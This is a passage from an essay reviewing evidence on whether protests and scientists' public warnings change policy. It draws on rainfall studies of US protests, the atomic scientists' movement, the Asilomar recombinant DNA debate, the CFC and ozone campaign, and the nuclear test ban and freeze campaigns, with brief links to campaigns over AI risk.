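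This evidence is stronger than almost anything else on protest, but it has weaknesses. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer than hundreds of independent comparisons, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than standard calculations suggest. The rallies also launched the movement, so dry weather could determine whether a town got a local group at all, which is unlikely to be true of a later march by an established movement. That may be why news of large climate marches did not change Germans' voting intentions in the experiment by Schieferdecker and colleagues. Participants learned that a protest had happened, but no new organisation appeared in their town.

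The Tea Party also had wealthy donors, sympathetic television coverage and a major party ready to take its votes. Even so, it lost its biggest fight of that period when Congress passed President Obama's health-care law in March 2010. The extra Republican votes came in the November election, eight months later.

### Peaceful and violent protest

Omar Wasow used similar methods in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) to study whether protesters' tactics matter. He examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, along with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and election results.

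Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or white mobs attacked, led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. When protesters were violent, coverage and public concern moved towards crime and disorder. To check that violence was the cause, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King's assassination. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's close presidential election, though that claim looks much weaker at the low end of this wide range.

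Wasow argues that protest works by getting journalists to frame an issue in a particular way, and that protesters only partly control this framing. The civil rights marchers got favourable coverage partly because their opponents beat them in front of cameras. Campaigners against a technology in a democracy will seldom face such violence, so a peaceful march may get them little coverage of any kind.

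Violence doesn't always push voters to the right. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared local votes on school funding before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Support for spending on public schools rose after the riot. These were votes on local services in one city, while Wasow studied a national election in which one candidate ran on law and order. That difference may explain the different results, but two cases aren't enough to be sure.

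### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Most movements contain both moderate groups and a radical flank, meaning groups with more extreme tactics or demands. Moderates often fear that the radicals will discredit the whole movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people, using the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and another group in the same movement that was sometimes radical and sometimes not.

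People supported the moderate group more when the other group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only made extreme demands. The researchers' explanation is that a group that holds legal marches looks more reasonable, and is easier to identify with, next to one that destroys property.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, found that extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them, even though such actions are good at attracting publicity. This is compatible with the previous result, since a radical group can lose supporters itself while gaining some for more moderate groups. But a movement with no well-known moderate group would lose support without that benefit.

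Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed the same people before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, had risen from about 50% to about 53%. There was no comparison group, because everyone in the country could hear about the protest, so other news that month might have caused a change that small.

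### Limits of the American evidence

Gilens's data cover only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Most of these were already under discussion in Washington, so the data are of little use for explaining how an unfamiliar risk first gets onto the agenda. Kingdon's interviews are more useful for this, but they cover only two policy areas in the 1970s.

The rainfall studies have a different limitation. They compare places with each other, so they can detect only effects that vary from place to place. If national television coverage of the Tea Party rallies or the 1968 riots changed opinion everywhere, opinion would have shifted in wet and dry counties alike, and the comparison would not show it. The real effects could be larger than the estimates, or smaller if there was also a national backlash.

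Both rainfall studies also measure success largely in votes for one of two parties. Voters worried about civil rights or taxes in those years could tell which party was closer to their views, but the parties may not differ on a technology's risks. In that case, even a large shift in opinion gives neither party a reason to fear losing. In countries with different electoral systems or more accessible courts, campaigners have other ways to influence policy that this research doesn't cover.

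The demands were also domestic, so Congress could cut taxes or protect voting rights without another country's agreement. PauseAI describes a reluctance to slow down alone, which would be an obstacle to an AI pause. American voters cannot unseat another country's leaders, and none of these studies tests whether pressure at home can bring rival governments to an agreement.

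## What happened when scientists warned the public about their own inventions?

Research on polls and protests offers little evidence about campaigns started by a technology's own experts. Three such campaigns are well documented. Physicists warned the public about the atomic bomb after 1945. From 1974, biologists warned about gene splicing and chemists about CFCs, the gases that propelled many spray cans. The chemists fit less well because they found a danger in a product that other people invented and sold. All three groups got part of what they asked for, though public alarm was never the only reason.

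### The letter that started a bomb programme

Physicists first warned a president about the atomic bomb before any such bomb existed. In 1939 they realised that one splitting uranium atom could set off others in a chain reaction. Some feared that Nazi Germany would use this to make a weapon, and a handful asked colleagues to stop publishing their data, according to Time's *Doomsday*. That August, with help from the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, he said that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that he believed Germany was supporting the research. He urged the United States to support it too.

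Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, presented the letter to him on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day, and within a week Roosevelt had set up a committee. By November it had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020). The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, began in 1942.

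The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt vital, while the Department of Energy calls Roosevelt's approval only the first of many decisions. In the almost three years between the letter and the Manhattan Project, British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and the United States entered the war. The letter probably brought the programme forward, but the United States would very likely have started one without it.

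The letter led to the research Szilard wanted, but he wanted it because he feared a German bomb, and the German programme never came close to producing one. By 1945 he was afraid of what his own side would do. He and 68 other project scientists wrote to President Truman arguing against dropping the bomb on Japan. None of the scientists' early appeals for restraint succeeded, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

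Warning that a technology could be terribly destructive also implies that it would work. A government can conclude that nobody should have it, or that it should build it before its rivals do. Leo Szilard helped start the US atomic bomb programme because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, but he couldn't stop the programme once that threat had gone. Governments could draw either conclusion from AI researchers' warnings about how powerful their systems may become.

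Seeing a weapon work probably gives leaders a stronger reason to build one than any letter does. Stalin began a bomb programme in 1943, after his spies reported on the American and British programme. But he gave his own programme top priority only after Hiroshima, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

### The atomic scientists' movement

After Hiroshima, the scientists' groups at the Manhattan Project's laboratories kept quiet for two months, as the War Department had asked. They went public because of the May–Johnson bill, which Truman backed on 3 October 1945. It would have put atomic research under a commission with sweeping powers, and many scientists expected it to mean military control and lasting secrecy. By the end of October, people from every major project laboratory had met in Washington and founded a national federation, according to Drueding's undergraduate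 thesis on the movement, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004). It became the Federation of American Scientists, which still exists.

About 3,000 scientists joined the wider movement, and roughly 90% of those on the Manhattan Project supported the federation's mission, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*. Most active members were young, and only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government stayed out. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

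The young scientists lobbied Congress and ran what the American Physical Society calls an unprecedented public relations campaign. They mainly argued that nobody could keep a monopoly on the atomic bomb, that there was no defence against it, and that a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation (Smith, 1965, *A peril and a hope*).

The scientists won most of what they wanted on domestic control of atomic energy. The May–Johnson bill lost support in the autumn of 1945, and Truman dropped it. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and Truman signed it into law on 1 August 1946.

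The president backed the bill before the scientists began campaigning and withdrew his support within three months, which suggests that they influenced the outcome. Competition among senators over who would handle atomic energy also helped them, and McMahon made his name by chairing the committee responsible for it. The law fell well short of the scientists' hopes. As tension with the Soviet Union grew, Congress tightened the law's security rules, and the new commission spent much of its effort making bombs. The historian Paul Boyer writes in *Fallout* (1998) that the law created only the appearance of civilian control.

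The scientists' bigger goal was international control. Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) shows that they deliberately frightened people, reasoning that mass fear would produce a mass demand to abolish the bomb. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and include some science. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." A 1947 article in Reader's Digest imagined an atomic attack on New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing, some of them crushed while trying to leave the city.

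Some people who shared the scientists' goal disliked their use of fear. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more talk of what countries could gain by cooperating. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had lived on horror stories for two years and that fear was "an unreliable ally". As Boyer points out, his job also required him to speak well of atomic energy.

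Many thousands of Americans responded by holding discussions, writing to Congress and studying the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an official plan to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. In 1946 the United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, and after a few years of talks the negotiators declared a deadlock.

Public pressure in the United States did not bring the Soviet Union to an agreement. The scientists were persuading Americans, but an agreement also depended on Stalin, who by then had his own bomb programme under way. Drueding gives the same reason why American public support achieved so little at the United Nations.

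### Did the fear feed the arms race?

Boyer argues that the campaign backfired, and that the arms race and the anti-Soviet hysteria of the early Cold War grew out of the terror the scientists had cultivated. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the campaigners, reached a similar conclusion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1951. He wrote that the campaign had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was without learning that negotiation was the best way out.

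The mechanism is plausible. The scientists' three main points were that the bomb was terrible, that the Russians would have one, and that nothing could stop it from getting through. A listener who accepted all three and then read in 1948 that the talks had stalled might fairly naturally want more bombs than the Russians, since the threat of retaliation was about the only protection left. When Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

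The dates fit the theory less well. The scientists' campaign peaked in 1946 and 1947, and by the end of 1947 many of them were worn out and had begun to leave. Truman's decision came a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, which would have frightened Americans whatever scientists had said about New York. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a history of arms control, describes repeated waves of anxiety after that, over the alliance between Russia and China, the Korean War, Soviet hydrogen bombs, fallout and the satellite Sputnik. Scientists' speeches caused none of these. The Soviet Union also built its arsenal without any public campaign to frighten its citizens.

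Boyer's evidence is mostly the order of events and the regrets of participants. He concedes that Soviet policy and anti-communism helped destroy the scientists' influence, and both probably did far more than the scientists to bring on the arms race. Fear also doesn't always lead the public to support more weapons. Boyer describes how, within a decade, fear of fallout was helping a new campaign press for a ban on nuclear tests.

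A weaker version of his claim holds up better. The scientists taught the public about a danger and offered a single remedy, and when that remedy failed they could not control what frightened people would want instead.

### The biologists who stopped their own work

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes and join pieces from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with bacterial genes. One possible next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to ask whether this was wise. Berg consulted other scientists and put off that part of the experiment. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during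 the later dispute, tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

Concern spread as the methods became easier. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

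The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide how to resume. They let in sixteen journalists on condition that nobody filed a story until the meeting was over. The evening before the final vote, lawyers on a panel told the scientists that the government would insist on having a say, and described what a lawsuit from an infected laboratory worker might look like. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. They were therefore already responding to the threat of outside regulation before there was much public alarm.

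The scientists agreed that the research should continue under safeguards. Four or five of them voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped call for the halt. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The NIH released its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

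### Cambridge has its say

During the Asilomar meeting, Science for the People circulated an open letter saying that biologists should not settle the matter without the public, but participants never formally discussed it. Sixteen months later, the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question after Harvard sought to convert a laboratory for riskier genetic work and some of its own biologists objected. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines.

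The mayor, Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". That July the council imposed a three-month halt and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

Scientists did badly at the hearings, partly because they answered in probabilities when asked whether there was zero risk. Cambridge Day, a local news site, interviewed Robert Neer for the fiftieth anniversary in 2026. Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, thought it noble of the biologists to have held back. But he said his neighbours took it as an admission of guilt, because they didn't see why the biologists would accept limits on their work if it were safe.

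The council then gave the question to seven residents with no experience in biological research. One was a nun who worked as a nurse, and another was a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides, and in December agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. The city made their recommendations law in 1977 and set up a committee to enforce it. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws.

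Of these three cases, Cambridge is probably the best example of alarm leading to a rule. The people who studied the matter longest were reassured, which was unusual for a campaign that began by invoking Frankenstein. The city's law applied to laboratories that NIH did not fund and gave residents a way to check on them.

Campaigners got less from Congress, where members introduced twelve bills on the research between 1976 and 1979 and none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to disagreement among members, some of whom wanted strong penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Fredrickson, who thought guidelines were easier to revise than laws, worked hard to keep the bills from passing. He estimated that the controversy took up between a third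 and a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978.

The rules loosened quickly. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and experiments with it had caused no known harm. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. A year later NIH relaxed physical precautions for some experiments with that strain, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The National Academies note that much of the oversight passed to committees at the laboratories' own institutions.

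This is how a precautionary rule should work when the feared harm does not occur, but the same thing would have happened if scientists had simply waited for the public to lose interest. The lack of accidents is the better explanation, because the rules had a procedure for revision from the start and NIH paid for experiments to test the risks. The public did get one lasting change in 1978, when the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had NIH add lay members, including the chairman, to its committee. Fredrickson came to think this had calmed the controversy.

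The alarm did not slow the business side of gene splicing. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the halt, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976. The halt concerned laboratory safety and did not settle who would own the results.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their paper on CFCs in June 1974. CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without getting used up, so a small amount does a lot of damage. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

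At a press conference that September, they called for an end to all releases of CFCs, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency. They also estimated that losing 10% of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. In their public statements, they singled out hairspray, deodorant and other products that people could easily do without. Aerosols then accounted for about half of the world's CFC use.

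Industry fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements against the science and attempts to discourage federal funding of ozone research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two chemists worked for Soviet intelligence.

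Shoppers and local governments acted first. Oregon passed a ban on CFC aerosols in 1975, and Berkeley and Ann Arbor acted too. Then the household goods company SC Johnson began selling CFC-free sprays and advertising against its competitors' products. Menon and Gillette followed. Almost every American company had stopped selling CFC aerosols before the federal government acted. According to The Attic's *How the World Saved the Planet* (2025), a popular history, aerosol sales had fallen by half by 1978. This is only a rough measure of the warning's effect, because by then the cans also had to carry a label.

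In 1976, meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported the ozone hypothesis, which gave regulators a firmer basis for acting. On 17 March 1978, three federal agencies announced a ban on non-essential CFC aerosols, according to EBSCO. Canada and Sweden also passed bans.

### What alarm could not do without a substitute

The replacement propellants were cheaper than CFCs, which made the American switch easy. In Mexico the saving was so large that the aerosol industry led a switch itself. But most of western Europe could buy the same propellants and went on filling cans with CFCs for years. European producers even denied that alternatives existed while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States, where the law required them. Alarm, company leadership and law probably explain a good part of the difference between the United States and Europe.

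Refrigerators used the same family of gases as aerosol sprays, and the same chemistry applied. But no cheap replacement existed, and few people would give up their fridge to protect the upper atmosphere. From 1976 to 1988, the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry denied the science and predicted economic disaster. Global CFC use in foams and solvents also grew quickly, so the victory over aerosols addressed a shrinking share of the problem.

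International action was slow until the mid-1980s. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been vanishing every spring. Its scientists blamed CFCs, though they had no proof yet. NASA turned the measurements into pictures of what people soon called the ozone hole, which let the public see a problem that had been invisible in 1974.

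In 1986, 79 American and European environmental groups demanded an end to CFCs within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging. That year DuPont, the largest producer, said it would accept international limits. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even the most expensive substitute would therefore cost less than $9 a kilogram, a small addition to the price of a refrigerator. The team thought that capturing and reusing the gases would cost even less.

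On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first limits were weak, but governments tightened them repeatedly from 1990 onwards, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls. The treaty's trade restrictions also made it expensive for a country to stay out.

The ozone hole is the most likely reason the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987 and not several years later. Like other focusing events, it amplified an existing effort, since governments had just created a framework to which a protocol could be added. Substitutes for CFCs and the industry's change of position explain why the treaty had real force so soon. American companies had also lost their aerosol market at home while European rivals kept theirs, so international limits would cost the Europeans more.

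Public alarm in the 1970s had a less direct effect. It helped to win the American ban, which EBSCO credits with making other countries more willing to discuss ozone. If the ozone hole had appeared without the ban, a CFC-free industry or a convention already in place, it would presumably still have caused an outcry, but governments would have started work later. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a single case.

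### What the scientists' standing added

Americans were in awe of the makers of the atomic bomb, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes. This got young, unknown physicists a hearing in Congress and space in national magazines. Their standing seems to have helped most in the debate over who should run the laboratories, a subject they plainly knew. It gave them no particular authority on how to deal with the Soviet Union, whose leaders had no reason to defer to them.

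The government could also take away scientists' standing. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or on the left found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work. The House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued the physicist Edward Condon for years and never proved anything against him. Other senior scientists kept their access, but the historian Benjamin Wilson argues in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that the elite advisers behind early arms control ended up protecting the military arrangements they seemed to be restraining.

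Unlike the physicists and chemists, the biologists could halt the dangerous work by not doing it. Berg's group needed only the agreement of a few hundred colleagues, most of whom depended on the same funders and read the same journals. The biologists' standing made the wider public take the danger seriously, but it no longer settled the debate once Nobel laureates were testifying on both sides. Saundra Graham, a Cambridge councillor, remarked that scientists must be badly divided if they needed politicians, "known to make crazy decisions", to decide for them.

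Molina and Rowland, the chemists who warned that CFCs damage the ozone layer, had no control over CFCs. Their expertise mattered because nobody could see or feel the damage, so the public would not have known about it without chemists. They were still accused of being Soviet agents, and regulators waited for the National Academy's report before acting. The insiders in the aerosol business were the manufacturers. When SC Johnson advertised against CFCs, it was contradicting its own industry, and it already had CFC-free aerosols to sell.

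## What did the mass campaigns against nuclear weapons achieve?

The atomic scientists of the 1940s were a few thousand people who lectured, wrote and lobbied. Two later campaigns were much larger. The first, from 1954 to 1963, opposed open-air nuclear tests, and the second, from 1980 to 1984, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals. A peace policy article from the University of Notre Dame (2025) cites both as evidence that progress in limiting nuclear arms has usually come from protest and organised advocacy. This claim is easier to defend for the first campaign than for the second.

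### Fallout in the milk

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout that was getting into food.

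Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so children who drink milk containing it build it into their bones and teeth. It gets into milk when rain brings it down onto pasture and cows eat the grass. About half of the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public from the Committee for Nuclear Information. Scientists and other residents of St. Louis founded the committee in April 1958, and that December it began asking parents for their children's milk teeth.

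Milk teeth suited the purpose because they form around the time of birth and fall out six or more years later, so the strontium in each one reflects the child's diet at the start of life. Schools, churches, dentists and scout groups helped collect about 320,000 of them, according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022). The survey also avoided some of the usual obstacles to joining a campaign, because posting a tooth cost a family almost nothing, they didn't have to take a position on the Soviet Union, and the danger under study was to their own child.

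The best-known finding is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. UNC's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says that the findings went to President Kennedy and the Senate and led to the test ban treaty of 1963. That cannot be true of the 50-fold figure, because a baby born in 1963 was still growing those teeth when governments signed the treaty and would not lose them until about 1969.

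Kennedy did know about the survey, though. He telephoned in the spring of 1962 to speak to one of the committee's founders, her son remembers. But he resumed American tests in the atmosphere that same spring. Her husband and fellow founder, the physician Eric Reiss, later presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

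National groups turned the worry into a political demand. The largest, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the New York Times. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a later advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, looks at a small girl with a furrowed brow. In May 1960 thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York, and 5,000 of them marched on to the United Nations. Women Strike for Peace began on 1 November 1961, when women in about 60 cities left their jobs and kitchens for a day to protest against the tests. Its organisers counted 50,000 strikers and spoke as mothers worried about fallout in milk.

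By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to nuclear testing then in force. Boyer thinks the campaign certainly strengthened opposition to the tests, but he notes that this opposition weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse.

### What produced the test ban

Foreign opinion worried Washington before any American mass campaign existed. In May 1954, more than three years before SANE's first advertisement, President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought a halt to testing might help. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, the United States and Britain followed that autumn, and none of the three held a full test for nearly three years.

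They spent that time trying to agree on a permanent ban, but disagreed about inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. He resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy followed. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record at the time (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). SANE and Women Strike for Peace were both active that year but could not prevent the tests.

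In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that it left Kennedy more passionate about arms control than any president he had known, according to the Nuclear Museum. Kennedy also wanted a test ban because he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop China from getting them. Khrushchev worried about West Germany getting the bomb, and the American negotiator thought he also hoped to use a treaty to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling.

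In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his insistence on banning all tests and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

The United States had proposed much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The Soviet answer changed in 1963, and American campaigners had little power to influence it. The missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China explain the timing better than the protests do. The campaign had its effect earlier, when it helped make American presidents want to offer a ban on atmospheric tests. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling more credit for moving Kennedy than he gave the government's own arms control officials. Wiesner was well placed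 to know, although he had long wanted a ban himself.

The treaty's limited scope isn't good evidence of the campaign's influence. The treaty banned the tests that frightened people, but the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests also removed the need for inspections. Diplomats could have agreed on the same text without the campaign.

### Why the testing and building went on

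Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have defeated it. The chiefs believed that security depended on constant testing. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered officers making the far-fetched argument that the Soviets might cheat by exploding bombs behind the moon. Kennedy won the chiefs over by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

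Both superpowers gave up little under the treaty because they could keep developing weapons underground. According to Boyer, the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them 50 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is less striking because the earlier period includes most of the three-year halt in testing. Both countries also kept building missiles and warheads, which the treaty did not restrict.

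The campaign that might have objected had mostly dispersed. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted 25 in 1964 and disbanded. The St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and moved on to other kinds of pollution, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

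Fallout had been an excellent issue for recruiting because it contaminated children's teeth, which made an abstract danger concrete. But many people who had joined because of fallout got what they wanted from the 1963 treaty. The remaining bombs were tested underground or kept in silos, where they harmed nobody unless there was a war. Kimball and Boese likewise think the treaty weakened the pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race.

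Boyer gives other reasons for the loss of interest. Nuclear power was getting glowing publicity, strategy had become a subject for specialists with security clearances, and a series of treaties gave an impression of progress. He adds that some of the public's relief was reasonable, because relations between the superpowers had improved and war had become less likely.

After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, although France did until 1974 and China until 1980. By one official estimate, fallout from the 1950s caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. The physicist Bernard Feld was right to call the treaty an "ecological blessing", but his other description, "an arms-control disaster", assumes that campaigners could have had a full ban if they had refused a partial one. Refusing would probably have meant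 no treaty at all, because in 1963 the Soviet Union would not accept a single inspection and the Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### One demand

By 1979 détente was failing, and American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them to ask both superpowers to stop at the same time, because most Americans would support that. Her proposal became the movement's single demand, a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze also covered missiles and aircraft that, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, were designed mainly to deliver those weapons. The demand was short enough to put on a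 ballot, and it answered the objection that America would be disarming alone.

Forsberg and another activist planned to win over peace groups, then large national organisations, then the general public, before bringing the freeze into elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait and put it on the ballot in November 1980, winning in 59 of 62 towns. According to an interview in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, most towns in the area also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised an arms build-up. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze.

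On 12 June 1982 the movement held what was then the largest political rally in American history, in New York's Central Park. Most accounts put the crowd at a million, but Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts it at about 750,000.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all except Arizona. It also won in Washington DC and in all but three of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it. These places had about a third of the national electorate. Some 18 million people voted and 60% were in favour, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Polls at the time found about 72% support, so the freeze did less well once voters had heard opponents, including the president, campaign against it.

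Congress was less convinced. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* noted in October 1982 that a freeze resolution had failed in the House of Representatives by two votes that summer. The House passed one 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, after amendments had weakened it. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the idea aside in October 1983. Even if both chambers had passed a resolution, it would only have urged Reagan to negotiate.

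The Democrats put the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan, who opposed it, won about 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters still supported the freeze, at least 31% must have both supported it and voted for Reagan (72 + 59 − 100). The freeze was popular, but it was not a priority for many of its supporters. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the typical American supported a freeze but did nothing about it.

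### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after the Senate vote, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Freeze groups had obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and written a manual for members who might be interviewed. Conservatives expected panic. In a White House memo titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) warned that the film could significantly affect public opinion.

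For *Before and after The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war had not shifted much, and no new campaign followed. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on the film, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country. None detected an effect on people's nuclear policy preferences.

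The film *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more for a few weeks, and gave them a bleaker picture of the aftermath, including their own chances of surviving. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, respondents were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, but less likely to think that anything they did would help. That drop is uncertain, because Fiske's review found no such change in people's belief that they could make a difference. It would matter if it were real, because she found that anti-nuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about the issue often and believing that citizens could affect it.

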